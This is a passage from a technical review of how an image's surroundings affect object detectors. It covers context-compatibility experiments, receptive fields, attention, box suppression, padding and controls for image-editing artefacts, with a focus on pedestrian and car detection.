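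Researchers could separate the two explanations by pasting a car and a bird into the same forest pictures and measuring how much harder each is to detect there than on a plain background. If clutter is the problem, detection should drop for both, but if typicality matters, it should drop more for the car.

The loss depends to some extent on the compatibility score. With the meaningless spelling score, performance stayed flat, so an arbitrary ordering of backgrounds does not produce the same curve. This control does not rule out texture as the explanation, because spelling is unrelated to both texture and typicality.

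### The same pattern in unedited photographs

Zlotnikov and colleagues also looked for the pattern in unedited COCO photographs. A classifier labelled the scene type of each of 4,952 pictures. They then scored each of the 36,335 objects by how compatible its class was with that scene type, sorted the objects by score, and divided them into fifths.

All five detectors did best in the middle fifth. In the least compatible fifth, their AP was 23% to 35% lower and misses were 29% to 66% higher. In the most compatible fifth, AP was 6% to 14% lower and misses were 8% to 23% higher.

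These figures cannot come from image editing. But each fifth contains different objects, and they may differ in class.

Suppose a detector finds 90% of cars and 50% of books, wherever they are. If the lowest fifth is half cars and half books, the detector finds 70% of the objects in it. If the middle fifth is nine-tenths cars, it finds 86%. The detector then misses 30% of objects in the lowest fifth and 14% in the middle one, more than a twofold difference, even though it does not use context.

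The formula for compatibility makes some difference between classes almost inevitable. Suppose people appear in half of all pictures, and each of the 365 scene types is equally common. Even if every picture of some scene type contained a person, its compatibility with people would be log 2 / log 365, or about 0.12. By the same calculation, an object found in 1% of pictures could reach 0.78. Only rarer objects with a specialised setting can therefore score near the top of the scale, so people score low even in their most typical surroundings.

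Object size could also matter. The classifier may label a scene a bus station if a bus fills the picture, but it will still label a beach "beach" if there is a tiny bus in the background. Small background objects would then collect in the lower fifths, and small objects are harder to detect. *Why Domain Matters* (2026), a study of underwater detection, found much better results for large objects than for small ones, mainly because the detector missed many of the small ones.

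Gairola and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison. They also use unedited COCO photographs and NPMI, but they score pairs of objects instead of an object and a scene. For each class, they select typical pictures, which contain at least one of the objects that most typically appear with it and none of the least typical ones, and atypical pictures, which have the opposite mix. They keep the two groups roughly equal in size within each class, for a total of 465 typical and 389 atypical pictures.

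The detectors still scored 5.4 to 9.5 AP points lower when objects appeared with atypical companions. Grounding DINO, for example, scored 57.7 on the typical pictures and 51.4 on the atypical ones, a relative loss of 11%. Its gap shrank from 6.3 to 5.4 points when Gairola and colleagues ranked the companions using a different image collection, Objects365.

The mix of classes is therefore unlikely to explain the whole loss in the least compatible fifth. The match is not exact, because the AP covers every labelled object in the pictures, including the companions, and the objects may still differ in size. The relative loss is also smaller than the 23% to 35% that Zlotnikov and colleagues found, perhaps because part of their figure comes from differences between the objects, or because a scene and a companion are different kinds of context.

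Gairola and colleagues used computer-generated images to vary only the background. The Co-DINO detector, trained in the standard way, scored 90.8 with a typical background and 87.9 with an atypical one, a gap of 2.9 points. A version trained without image augmentation had a gap of only 0.2 points. When the main object appeared with four other objects, the standard detector's gap between typical and atypical companions was 8.2 points. For these detectors, atypical surrounding objects seem to matter more than an atypical background.

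### Why would very typical surroundings do harm?

Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that when an object is pasted into an unsuitable place, the detector lacks the cues that normally help it form a candidate. In their account, the detector relies mostly on the object itself when the place is moderately suitable. In a very suitable place, the detector is tuned to a particular arrangement, size and lighting, which a pasted object may not match. They compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too narrowly.

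This explanation does not work well for the unedited photographs. A car photographed in a car park has the right light, the right size and a normal position, yet detectors also did worse in the most compatible fifth of these photographs. Either something else causes the decline in both experiments, or the two declines have different causes.

The peak seems less likely to be a general property of detectors, because it disappeared when compatibility was measured differently. Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the background replacement with a simpler score, the raw frequency with which an object and a setting occur together in COCO's captions. AP rose steeply, then levelled off once the frequency reached about 0.2.

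For a single class and equally common scene types, raw frequency and NPMI put the scenes in exactly the same order. They differ when a test combines several classes, because NPMI puts rare objects in specialised settings at the top, while raw frequency favours objects that are common everywhere. The missing peak therefore suggests that the decline comes partly from which classes are at the top of the scale. (The two scores also rely on different data, captions in one case and YOLO-World's detections in the other, which could contribute to the difference.)

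The level curve is also closer to what earlier research would predict. Barnea and Ben-Shahar (2019), in *Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection*, noted that explicit information about context often improves detectors only marginally. If a detector can already recognise most objects by their appearance, a more typical scene adds little.

Objects at the top of the NPMI scale might be hard to find for several reasons. Some typical settings hide what belongs in them, as the beaches hid the seals, and nine of the 30 classes in the main test are animals. Other typical settings are crowded, such as a library with long rows of books, and *Why Domain Matters* reports more misses in crowded scenes. Crowding could explain the decline in the unedited photographs but not in the composites with one object.

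The choice of backgrounds may explain this. The filter keeps only pictures without any detectable object, so a car park is empty, and a pizzeria without people, tables or chairs might be a close-up of a wall. This removes the things that make such places typical. The compatibility score belongs to the scene type, so a background can have a high score and still look unlike anything the detector has learned to associate with the object.

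A separate curve for each class would settle much of this. If detection of cars alone also peaks at moderate compatibility, the mix of classes does not explain the peak. If car detection instead rises and levels off, the peak in the combined results probably comes from averaging over different objects. For now, the drop in detection in unsuitable places is much better supported than the drop in very suitable ones.

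### Training on edited pictures

Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO26 with about 11,000 additional pictures, roughly 9% of the training set. Each version of the detector received pictures with one type of edit, such as a replaced background or a rotated object. On 990 unedited test pictures, all the new versions missed 9% to 22% fewer objects than a version trained only on ordinary pictures.

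The improvement may come with more false alarms. The version trained with replaced backgrounds missed 0.022 fewer objects per picture but returned 36% more boxes, so newly found objects can account for only a small part of the increase. The other boxes might be correct detections of objects that the test did not count, or they might be false alarms, which Zlotnikov and colleagues do not report for this comparison. They report higher AP, but AP and misses per picture add up to exactly 1 for every version, so the two columns contain the same information.

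Training with replaced backgrounds improved detection on such backgrounds only slightly. The detector trained this way kept 38.5% of its AP, compared with 34.6% for the ordinary retrained detector. Both figures are far below the 93% that the published YOLO26 kept in the main test, and Zlotnikov and colleagues do not explain the difference. Training with rotated objects helped much more on rotated objects, raising the share of AP kept from 59% to 82%.

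They also conclude that training with replaced backgrounds carries over to other changes, but the gain on tests of moved, rotated, shrunk and enlarged objects is 0.7 percentage points, not the 11.3 they report. On those four tests, the ordinary detector kept 87.2% of its AP and the specially trained one kept 87.9%. The reported gain is larger because the average for the ordinary detector also includes the test on replaced backgrounds, where it did very badly, while the average for the specially trained detector leaves that test out.

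## How do the surroundings reach a detector's output?

Information from outside a pedestrian's outline can enter a detector's processing at several points. Convolution layers blend neighbouring pixels, a rectangular box includes some background, attention layers combine distant parts of the image, and a final step may delete a box because of the boxes next to it. Few detectors have all of these features, so the same surroundings can affect two detectors through different steps.

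### Convolution and the receptive field

A convolution layer computes each output value from a small patch of its input, often 3 × 3. After one such layer, a value depends on 3 × 3 pixels of the photograph. After two it depends on 5 × 5, and after three on 7 × 7. This region is the value's receptive field. It grows faster once the network has shrunk its map of the image, because neighbouring values then lie further apart in the photograph. Each layer widens it according to

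new width = old width + (k − 1) · s,

where k is the width of the patch and s is the distance, in image pixels, between neighbouring values in the layer's input. In a map shrunk to a sixteenth of the photograph's width, one 3 × 3 layer adds 2 × 16 = 32 pixels.

*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* derives the general formulas and comes with a software library. *receptive field*, a GitHub page about the library, lists receptive fields of 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 1,027 for ResNet-101. A ResNet-50 value at the centre of the pedestrian can therefore depend on the image up to 241 pixels away on either side, about six times the person's width.

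Distant pixels usually have little influence on a detector's output. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found that influence falls off from the centre of the receptive field roughly like a bell curve, so the effective field is only a fraction of the theoretical one. The asphalt at a person's feet should therefore normally matter more than the skyline. Successive layers also keep mixing information from the object and its surroundings. This may be why the mask pooling of Son and colleagues, which separates road users from background at one early stage, did not remove all of the performance loss on new backgrounds.

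### Cropping the photograph or the feature map

Kayhan and van Gemert (2022), in *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors*, divide detectors into three designs. R-CNN, an early deep detector, crops each candidate region from the photograph and runs the network on the crop alone, which removes everything beyond the box. Faster R-CNN runs the network on the whole photograph and then crops the region from the feature map, the grid of values that the convolutions produce. The surroundings can still affect its output, because the values inside the crop were computed from receptive fields that can extend beyond the box. YOLO detectors do not crop at all.

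To measure the difference, Kayhan and van Gemert built a small network of each type and made artificial pictures from photographs of clothes. The network has to tell whether the top left quarter of each picture shows a pullover or a shirt. The other three quarters are the context.

| Accuracy (%) | Crop the photograph | Crop the feature map | No crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black surroundings | 87.9 | 88.1 | 86.9 |
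| Random garments | 87.9 | 86.7 | 83.7 |
| Usual companions in 75% of cases | 87.9 | 89.3 | 90.4 |
| Same companions every time | 87.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Same companions in training, swapped in the test | 87.9 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

A network given only the garment is right about 88% of the time. When the companions always indicated the correct answer in training, the two designs with access to them came to rely on them almost completely and were wrong nearly every time after the swap. Of these two designs, the one without a crop was more sensitive in every condition.

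Driving data is more like the 75% condition, since most but not all pedestrians are in ordinary places. In that condition, the companions added only 1.2 and 3.5 points compared with black surroundings. Kayhan and van Gemert did not test those networks with swapped companions, which would have been the closest match to a pedestrian on a motorway.

They attribute the leak through the feature map to large receptive fields, but even a small one seems to be enough. Their networks have only two 3 × 3 convolution layers and two pooling layers. If each pooling layer halves the map, as is usual, the formula above gives a receptive field of 10 pixels. The cropped map would contain traces of only a narrow strip of each neighbouring garment, and this strip was enough to reduce accuracy to 1.8%.

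They also tested full-size detectors on COCO photographs, blacking out everything outside the object's box and then restoring the surroundings step by step. Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 were most accurate with 100 pixels of surroundings on each side, at 90.2% and 87%. For three-quarters of the classes, accuracy was higher with only part of the surroundings than with the full picture. Without any surroundings, Faster R-CNN's accuracy fell by 61% on bottles, and YOLOv3's fell by more than 65% on handbags and books but rose slightly on cats and giraffes.

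In the reverse test, the researchers blacked out the object and kept the surroundings. R-CNN dropped to chance, about 1 in 80. Faster R-CNN stayed far above chance, and YOLOv3 was 4.7% more accurate with the object hidden than with the surroundings hidden. Both could still identify hidden traffic lights, but their accuracy on dogs and fire hydrants fell by more than 70%.

Some of this success may come from the black rectangle. A tall, narrow rectangle above a street is a good hint that a traffic light belongs there. R-CNN could not use that hint, because it stretches every crop to the same square. The three detectors also have different networks and training, so where they crop does not fully explain the gaps between their results.

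### Proposals and rectangular boxes

These experiments measured whether a detector correctly labels an object at a known location, but a detector on the road must first find that location. Faster R-CNN does this with a region proposal network, which scores many regions of the feature map on whether they contain any object and passes only the highest-scoring ones on for labelling. The scores come from the same blended feature map, so unfamiliar surroundings can lower them. If the network doesn't select the pedestrian's region, the labelling stage never processes it, even when the person is clearly visible.

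Losses at the proposal stage would fit the finding of Zlotnikov and colleagues that many objects on unsuitable backgrounds had no candidate. Faster R-CNN, which has this stage, also had the largest rise in misses of their five detectors. But misses more than doubled for YOLO26 too, which has no separate proposal stage, so these losses can be only part of the explanation.

Faster R-CNN pools the values inside a rectangle for each region it selects, and because a person does not fill a rectangle, some of those values come from the background. In the original form of this step, the detector divides the rectangle into smaller windows and keeps the largest value in each. If a striped railing behind the person's legs produces a stronger response than the legs do, the detector keeps the railing's value. It can then confuse the railing with the legs even if its receptive field ends exactly at the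 edge of the rectangle.

### The cat and the zebra

Rosenfeld and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the background inside the box from the effect of the background outside it. They used a picture of a partly hidden cat that YOLOv3 labelled as a zebra.

They first blacked out everything outside the detected box. The label remained "zebra", so the mistake did not depend on anything outside the box. When they also blacked out the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the label changed to "cat". The visible part of the animal was therefore enough to identify it, and the other pixels in the box had caused the error. Finally, they filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label changed to "dog", although the cat's pixels had not changed.

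The last step shows that information from outside the box can change the label. It does not show that the detector had learned to expect dogs in such places, because the noise does not depict a place. Any strong, meaningless signal might cause the detector to label a half-hidden cat as a similar animal. A black background is not neutral either, and these results come from a single picture.

YOLOv3 also takes the class from a single cell of its feature map rather than pooling over a box, so the pixels inside the box probably matter most because they are close to that cell. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that this mixing of features causes most of the effects in their study. The cat example makes that plausible, but testing it would require repeating the same masking steps on many of their transplants.

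### Attention across the whole image

Transformer detectors have a route with no built-in limit on distance. In the original design, DETR, which *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020) introduced, a convolutional network produces a feature map and attention layers then update every position in it. Each position receives a weighted sum of information from all positions:

update at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · vⱼ.

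Here vⱼ is the information at position j, and the weights aᵢⱼ, which the network computes from the image, add up to 1. For example, a position on the pedestrian might give a total weight of 0.7 to the person and 0.2 to the road. That 0.2 counts the same in the weighted sum whether the road is at the person's feet or at the far edge of the picture.

A fixed set of vectors called object queries then collects information from the map. Each query returns either a box with a class or "no object". The queries exchange information with each other, so a detection in one place can affect the output in another. Later versions limit some of these connections. In Deformable DETR, for example, each query samples only a few points of the map around a reference point.

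Detectors that use attention or a text prompt still depend on context. All three transformer detectors that Zlotnikov and colleagues tested missed more objects on unsuitable backgrounds. Gairola and colleagues compared detectors' accuracy on objects with typical and atypical companions. Co-DINO, another transformer detector, had both the largest gap, 9.5 AP points with a ResNet-50 backbone, and the smallest, 5.4 points with Swin-L, a larger transformer backbone.

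In Grounding DINO, the open-vocabulary detector, the prompt specifies what to look for, but the image features have still passed through layers that mix information from an object and its surroundings. Further training on COCO images with extra objects pasted in raised its overall AP by 1.6 to 2.0 points but narrowed its gap only from 6.3 points to between 5.6 and 6.2. These detectors differ in backbone, training data and design, so the figures do not show how much of the gap comes from attention.

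Some researchers deliberately give detectors more context. In *Don't let the information slip away*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that current detectors neglect the background, even though a car is more likely to be on a road than in an office. They train a small branch to recognise nine kinds of background, such as road, grass and sky, and then add it to transformer detectors. On COCO, the AP of one RT-DETR model rose from 48.9 to 54.6, and that of a larger one from 53.1 to 55.7, but a newer version, RT-DETRv2-L, gained only 0.3 points.

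Li and colleagues' premise is doubtful, since Kayhan and van Gemert's tests show that ordinary detectors already use the background heavily. Some of the gain from the branch may come from the extra parameters and pretraining. But if even part of it comes from background information, a detector can move up the COCO ranking by relying more on context, because COCO's test photographs mostly show objects in their usual places. Li and colleagues do not report how the branch affects the detection of objects in unusual places.

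### How one box can delete another

Many detectors produce several overlapping boxes for the same person and need to remove the duplicates. Non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set IoU, and repeats this with the remaining boxes.

Suppose two pedestrians walk close together, and the detector returns three "person" boxes of 40 by 100 pixels, each 10 pixels further right than the last. Box A fits the first pedestrian, box C fits the second, and box B straddles both. The IoU is 0.6 between A and B and between B and C, but 0.33 between A and C. The IoU limit is 0.5. A pasted signpost then covers the leftmost 10 pixels of box A, which lie outside the other two boxes, and lowers A's score.

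| Box | Score before | Result before | Score after | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | Kept | 0.65 | Deleted by B |
| B | 0.70 | Deleted by A | 0.70 | Kept |
| C | 0.60 | Kept | 0.60 | Deleted by B |

Before the edit, A deletes B, so the detector keeps C. After the edit, B has the highest score and deletes both A and C, so the detector returns one person instead of two. This happens even though the signpost did not touch the second pedestrian and C's score did not change.

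Each link in such a chain needs two boxes that overlap heavily, so the chain can extend along a crowd or a row of parked cars but not across an empty stretch of road. Most detectors also run suppression separately for each class. Such a chain is therefore unlikely to explain why a detector stops detecting a lone object on a new background.

Most transformer detectors replace this suppression step with a learned one. *DS-Det* (2025) points out that suppression with a fixed limit can delete real objects that overlap. In the learned alternative it describes, only one query per object counts as correct during training, so the scores of similar queries gradually fall. This works only if the queries exchange information.

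*MDS-DETR* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) makes the exchange between queries explicit by sorting them by confidence and letting each one use information only from those ranked above it. The detector learns to suppress a query when a more confident one covers the same object. If a signpost lowers the first pedestrian's score in such a detector, the ranking changes and the second pedestrian's score may change too. The effect can extend beyond neighbouring boxes because there is no fixed overlap limit, though a well-trained detector should have learned to ignore unrelated boxes.

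### Position in the frame

The edge of the photograph also influences the output. A 3 × 3 filter centred on an outermost pixel extends beyond the picture, and networks usually fill in the missing values with zeros. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) showed in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* that this zero padding lets a network infer an object's position in the frame.

A filter's output can depend on where an object is in the picture. Suppose a filter copies every value in a row of five pixels one step to the left. If only the last pixel is bright, the row 0 0 0 0 1 becomes 0 0 0 1 0. If only the first is bright, the row 1 0 0 0 0 becomes 0 0 0 0 0, because the bright pixel has moved out of the picture. The highest output value is therefore 1 for an object on the right and 0 for an object on the left. Deeper networks can distinguish positions even far from the edge. A ResNet-18 could still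 distinguish the top left from the bottom right with 128 pixels of black border around the picture.

Kayhan and van Gemert tested whether a network would use an object's position in the picture when the task did not require it. The network had to classify whether a red square was to the left or the right of a green one. In the training pictures, the squares were always near the top for one answer and near the bottom for the other. A network with ordinary zero padding scored 99.8% on test pictures that followed this pattern and 8.4% on pictures that reversed it. With wider padding, which lets every part of the filter pass over every pixel, it scored 89.7% on both.

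Padding can also cause errors without any such pattern in the data. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) investigated a traffic light detector that found a light with a high score in one video frame and missed it in the next. They fed the network a blank image and found lines in its feature maps that could only have come from the padding. In a band near the top of the frame, these lines made the detector more likely to predict "background". A clearly visible traffic light inside the band scored 7%, but the detector found it when they shifted the picture up or down. Padding with mirrored image values instead of zeros removed the blind spot.

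Shifting the whole picture left the traffic light with the same pole, street and sky around it, so a learned association between traffic lights and their usual surroundings cannot explain why the detector missed it. This kind of shift tests the effect of position. Replacing the background tests the effect of the scene, because the road users stay in the same place in the frame, so the losses that Son and colleagues measured on random backgrounds are not due to position.

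Detectors can still learn to use position as a cue on real roads, because most pedestrians appear in a similar band of the image when the camera is fixed to a car. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) found that at least 1.5% to 3% of the filters in deep convolutional networks specialise in detecting padding. Transformer detectors don't need padding as a position cue, because DETR's object queries are learned codes for position.

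### Why training favours the surroundings

Training encourages the network to use information from all these routes, especially to detect small or half-hidden road users. The routes would be harmless if the network learned to ignore that information.

Suppose a detector adds up the evidence for a person in log-odds. A clear pedestrian's own pixels contribute 4 (a probability of 0.98), and a faint pedestrian's contribute 0.5 (a probability of 0.62). A sidewalk adds 1 to either. The usual training loss is −ln(probability of the right answer), so using the sidewalk reduces the loss by 0.01 for the clear pedestrian and by 0.27 for the faint one. Nearly all the benefit of learning about sidewalks therefore comes from faint pedestrians.

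Suppose that a motorway subtracts 2, and that one faint pedestrian in 1,000 is on a motorway. The detector gives this person a probability of 0.18 instead of 0.62, which increases the loss by 1.2. The other 999 reduce the loss by a total of 272. Training will therefore favour the detector that uses the surroundings, even though it misses the person on the motorway at a threshold of 0.5. The clear pedestrian would still get a probability of 0.88 on a motorway.

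Roads are also an easy cue to learn because, as Son and colleagues point out, they are plentiful and uniform. The 40 by 100 pixel box, by contrast, covers only 0.2% of the roughly two million pixels in a Cityscapes image.

Cao and Johnson (2021), in *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors*, found signs that detectors rely on context more for small objects. They adjusted the pixels of an image until a detector trained on COCO was confident that a chosen box contained a given object, such as a car. They placed no requirement on the rest of the image, but surroundings still appeared. Small cars appeared with roads or houses, and small dogs with people. The largest objects appeared as loose parts and textures with little coherent context. When they repeated the process 1,000 times per class, a person appeared near more than 20% of the beds, but beds rarely appeared near people.

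These images show which surroundings raise a detector's score, but not how far the score would fall in a photograph without them. The difference between small and large objects could also be partly geometric, because a small box leaves most of the receptive field free for surroundings, while a large one may fill it.

Gairola and colleagues tried to weaken the pairings that a detector learns by pasting extra objects into Co-DINO's training pictures, favouring ones that rarely occur with the main object, and by adding some generated scenes with unusual combinations. On generated test pictures, the gap between typical and atypical companions fell from 6.3 AP points with standard training to 1.0. On real COCO photographs, it fell only from 9.2 to 8.8. The added scenes came from the same image generator as the test pictures, so some of the larger improvement may be due to the detector's familiarity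 with that generator's style.

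## How much of the effect comes from the image editing?

A pedestrian cut out of a sunny street and pasted onto an overcast motorway has a hard outline, lighting that doesn't match the scene and no shadow. If a detector misses this pedestrian, the cause may be the editing rather than the new surroundings, and the detector might easily find a real person in the same spot. This objection applies to most of the experiments so far, because changing the surroundings usually means editing the image. Inspecting the images by eye can't rule it out, since a network may react to traces of editing that people barely notice.

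The editing traces may also be strongest in the pictures that matter most to the experiment, those that show a pedestrian in an unusual place. Two sidewalks in the same city often have similar light, ground and camera height, so a pedestrian moved from one to the other fits in fairly well. A motorway or a forest may differ from a sidewalk in all three. A detector that ignored the type of place could therefore still do worse in unusual places, because the pastes there are worse.

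Wrong size is the easiest of these errors to calculate. A person of height H at distance Z appears f · H / Z pixels tall, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. On flat ground, the person's feet are f · C / Z pixels below the horizon, where C is the camera's height. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives H / C at any distance. This ratio is 1.13 for a 1.7-metre person and a camera 1.5 metres above the ground, so a cut-out 85 pixels tall should have its feet 75 pixels below the horizon. If its feet were only 37.5 pixels below the horizon, the same cut-out would look like a person 3.4 metres tall.

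Shrinking the cut-out to half its height corrects its size but removes detail, and Zlotnikov and colleagues found that this loss of detail can itself cause misses. A fair comparison of two places should therefore put the pedestrian at the same distance from the camera in both.

### Separating the paste from the place

The most direct control is to paste the object back where it came from. The surroundings are then the same as before, so any drop in detection comes from the editing. Copying the pixels and putting them straight back would leave the picture unchanged, so the object needs to go through every step of the real transplant, including any rescaling, blending and repainting of the hole.

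Pasting the object at another plausible place adds the effects of an ordinary move, such as a new position in the frame and a new pattern behind the object. Varying the blending tests whether the object's outline affects detection. If hard and soft edges give the same miss rate, the edge probably isn't causing the misses, though the light and the shadow could be.

Removal experiments need a different control, such as erasing an unrelated object. If erasing a rubbish bin changes the detector's output as much as erasing a car of the same size, the inpainting is a more likely cause than the missing car. Unedited photographs avoid all of these problems, but they show different objects in different places, so the objects in one place may be harder to detect than those in another.

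Suppose researchers test the same 100 pedestrians in four conditions, with these invented results:

| Condition | Recall | Drop from the row above | What the drop measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | 0.90 | – | – |
| Pasted back in the same place | 0.84 | 0.06 | The editing |
| Pasted at another plausible place | 0.80 | 0.04 | The move |
| Pasted at an implausible place | 0.62 | 0.18 | The implausibility |

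The implausibility of the place accounts for 0.18 of the 0.28 drop between the untouched and implausible conditions, or about two-thirds. Researchers who tested only those two conditions might attribute the whole drop to the place.

This subtraction assumes that the editing does equal harm everywhere, which is doubtful. A pedestrian pasted back into the original place still has the right lighting, so the 0.04 is the first figure that includes harm from wrong lighting. If the lighting fits even worse in the implausible place, part of the 0.18 is also an editing effect. Comparing two places in the same photograph, such as the sidewalk and the middle of the lane beside it, would reduce this problem.

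Repeating the last two conditions with a softer edge around the pasted object would also help separate the effect of the editing from that of the place. If recall rose from 0.80 to 0.81 in the plausible place and from 0.62 to 0.75 in the implausible one, the gap would shrink from 0.18 to 0.06. Most of the apparent effect of the place would then have come from the edge.

Measuring the smaller differences reliably requires more than 100 pedestrians. If detections fell from 90 to 84, the detector could have missed eight pedestrians it had found before and found two it had missed. If pasting made no difference, ten changes would still split at least that unevenly by chance about one time in nine.

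### Cut edges in training pictures

The most detailed measurements of blending concern pictures used for training, not testing. Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017), in *Cut, Paste and Learn*, wanted to detect particular packaged products in a kitchen. They pasted photographs of the products onto random indoor backgrounds, trained Faster R-CNN on the resulting images, and tested it on real kitchen photographs.

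When Dwibedi and colleagues trained a detector on images with objects pasted in with hard edges, it reached an mAP50 of 65.9. Blurring the edges raised this to 68.9, but Poisson blending, which adjusts the object's colours to merge smoothly with the background, lowered it to 58.4. A mixture of blending methods gave 72.4. The score rose to 73.7 when the training set contained several copies of each scene that differed only in the blending, and to 76.2 when they also pasted in objects that the detector was supposed to ignore.

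Their explanation is that the detector learns to look for the traces of pasting. If every product in the training pictures has a cut edge and nothing else does, the detector can find the products by their edges alone, which doesn't work in a real kitchen. Training on copies with different blending makes any one kind of edge less useful. The objects to be ignored have the same edges as the products, so the detector needs to learn what the products look like.

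Every blending method affected detection, too. Compared with hard edges, Poisson blending raised the AP for one product from 59.0 to 73.5 and lowered it for another from 57.7 to 20.7. Poisson blending also changes the object's pixels, which a transplant experiment is supposed to keep the same.

These losses do not carry over directly to transplant tests, because the kitchen detector was trained on images with cut edges and then tested on images without them. In a transplant test, a detector trained on ordinary photographs is tested on images with cut edges, and a crisp outline might even make a pasted pedestrian easier to find.

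Dwibedi and colleagues thought that a realistic local appearance mattered more than where the object was placed. They argued that a cup detector should work about as well whether the cup is on a table or on the ground. In *Modeling Visual Context is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets*, Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid (2018) found that this did not hold for detectors of whole categories, such as boats or birds, and they used a form of pasting back to find out why.

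Dvornik and colleagues trained separate detectors for aeroplanes, bicycles, birds, boats and bottles, and tested them on unedited photographs. Ordinary training gave an average AP of 50.7. When every training example was an object cut out and pasted into a random scene, the average fell to 33.9. Either the pasting or the objects being in the wrong places could have caused this drop. The researchers therefore enlarged each object by 20% to 50% and pasted it over the original, so that every object had editing traces but was still in its usual place. Training on these images gave an average AP of 51.6.

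(The paper gives the average for ordinary training as 48.7, but its five class scores average 50.7. Pasting back therefore gained about one point, not three.)

Pasting objects back did no visible harm, while pasting them in random places lowered the result by about 18 points in comparison. *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding*, a longer version of the study, also describes slightly changing the colour of each pasted object to imitate mismatched lighting. Still, the enlargement gives the detector more varied sizes to learn from, which may hide some harm from the editing. A slight colour change is also milder than the mismatch between a sunny cut-out and a dark street.

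In another experiment with all 20 classes, Dvornik and colleagues kept the real examples and added pasted ones. One version pasted objects in random places. Another used a network to predict, from the surroundings of an empty box, which kind of object belonged there. The table shows the results for road users. The figures for ordinary training are the results with pasting minus the reported gains.

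| AP on unedited photographs | Ordinary training | With objects in random places | With objects in predicted places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 66.7 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| Bicycle | 64.3 | 66.5 | 68.6 |
| Motorcycle | 64.2 | 66.1 | 69.0 |
| Car | 69.7 | 70.0 | 72.4 |
| Bus | 66.5 | 66.5 | 73.3 |
| All 20 classes | 58.0 | 56.9 | 62.0 |

Random placement lowered the overall average, but not the score of any of these five classes. The position of the pasted examples made almost no difference for people, while buses gained the most from suitable placement. The table is weak evidence about pedestrians on motorways, because the pictures are everyday photographs rather than views from a car, and the real examples may have compensated for the badly placed ones. But it does suggest that results for boats and bottles don't predict results for people well.

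An object's appearance can matter even when its position stays the same. *BodyBridge* (2026) added about 900 generated frames to a pedestrian detector's training data. It compared several versions of these frames, with the same boxes but different-looking people. On KITTI street images, the version with the most accurate poses left AP roughly unchanged, while the less accurate versions lowered it by 1.0 to 3.9 points.

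### Putting road users back into the street

A few experiments have tested detectors on road users that an editor put back, or inserted, into real streets. Buburuzan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *MObI*, built an image generator that repaints a car or pedestrian in the camera picture and also in the lidar scan, a set of distance measurements made with a laser. It takes a reference picture of the object and a 3D box that fixes where the new version should be. In their test of realism, plain copying and pasting of a different object into the box had a score of 15.3, compared with 9.0 for the generator. (The score, FID, measures how far the edited patches differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.)

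In one test, 372 road users in nuScenes scenes were replaced, one per frame, with new versions in the same places. Each new version was based on a picture of the same object at another moment. A detector that uses both camera and lidar had an average precision (AP) of 88.5 for cars in the original scenes and 87.8 in the edited ones. For pedestrians, AP fell from 87.3 to 86.3. The average error in a car's position doubled from 0.15 to 0.30 metres, and the error in its direction rose from about 1 degree to 9.

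The small drop in AP could hide a larger effect on the replaced objects, because AP covers every car or pedestrian in the scene, including the untouched ones. If the generator replaces one in ten pedestrians and the detector then misses 10% of the replaced ones, recall over all pedestrians falls by only one percentage point. The position and direction errors don't reflect these misses either, because they are measured only on objects that the detector found.

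The test also used easy objects. Each was at least 100 by 100 pixels and mostly visible, and the lidar scan could help where the camera picture looked wrong. The result shows that a good edit need not affect a detector much, but we can infer little from it about small pedestrians with hard outlines.

Ma and colleagues' test with plain-coloured crosswalks is closer to a true paste-back, because the researchers put the cut-outs of people back in their original places. The detector still found everyone, but a perfect detection rate may miss some harm, since a pedestrian whose confidence score falls from 0.95 to 0.60 can still count as detected.

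A general-purpose detector found 99.3% of the rendered pedestrians and cars that Theodoridis and colleagues inserted into images. The editing therefore cannot have lowered recall by more than 0.7 percentage points overall, or by more than 4.3 points for the group that the detector found least often.

However, their renderings are much more careful than a cut-out. The software places each object on the ground that the lidar measured, blurs it by about half a pixel, adds camera noise, and adjusts its colours to the scene. The researchers also checked 100 of the wide-angle dataset's camera views by hand and found no objects that wrongly covered, or disappeared behind, something in the street.

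Theodoridis and colleagues also considered whether the driving models had failed to brake because they treated the inserted objects as artefacts. They ran three of the models on 308 scenes with a real stationary vehicle ahead, and edited only the information about the car's own motion. When the vehicle was one second away or less, none of the models produced a safe plan. At two seconds, between 23% and 29% of the plans were safe. Since these three models also fail to brake for real vehicles, poor rendering cannot be the main reason for their failures.

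### Leaving the pasted object out of the score

Another way to deal with a bad paste is to ignore the pasted object and check everything else. Wang and Su's program, MetaOD, does this through metamorphic testing, a software engineering method that finds errors by comparing outputs when the right answer is unknown. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 0.7, but a correct program must return the same value for 0.7 and π − 0.7, so if the two outputs differ, the program has an error.

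Wang and Su's method, MetaOD, compares a detector's outputs before and after an insertion in the same way. It treats the original detections as the correct answer and requires an mAP of 100%, so a cyclist's box can move by a few pixels but not disappear. Wang and Su leave the inserted object out of the comparison because an unnatural blend could affect its detection, so MetaOD cannot measure whether a detector finds a pedestrian inserted in an unusual place.

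Of the 38,345 pictures with errors, 28,959 came from the first insertion points, close to an existing object, and 9,386 from the later search nearer the middle of the group. In the failures they checked by hand, Wang and Su found that the detectors had missed an existing object or reported one that was not there, but found no wrong labels or badly misplaced boxes.

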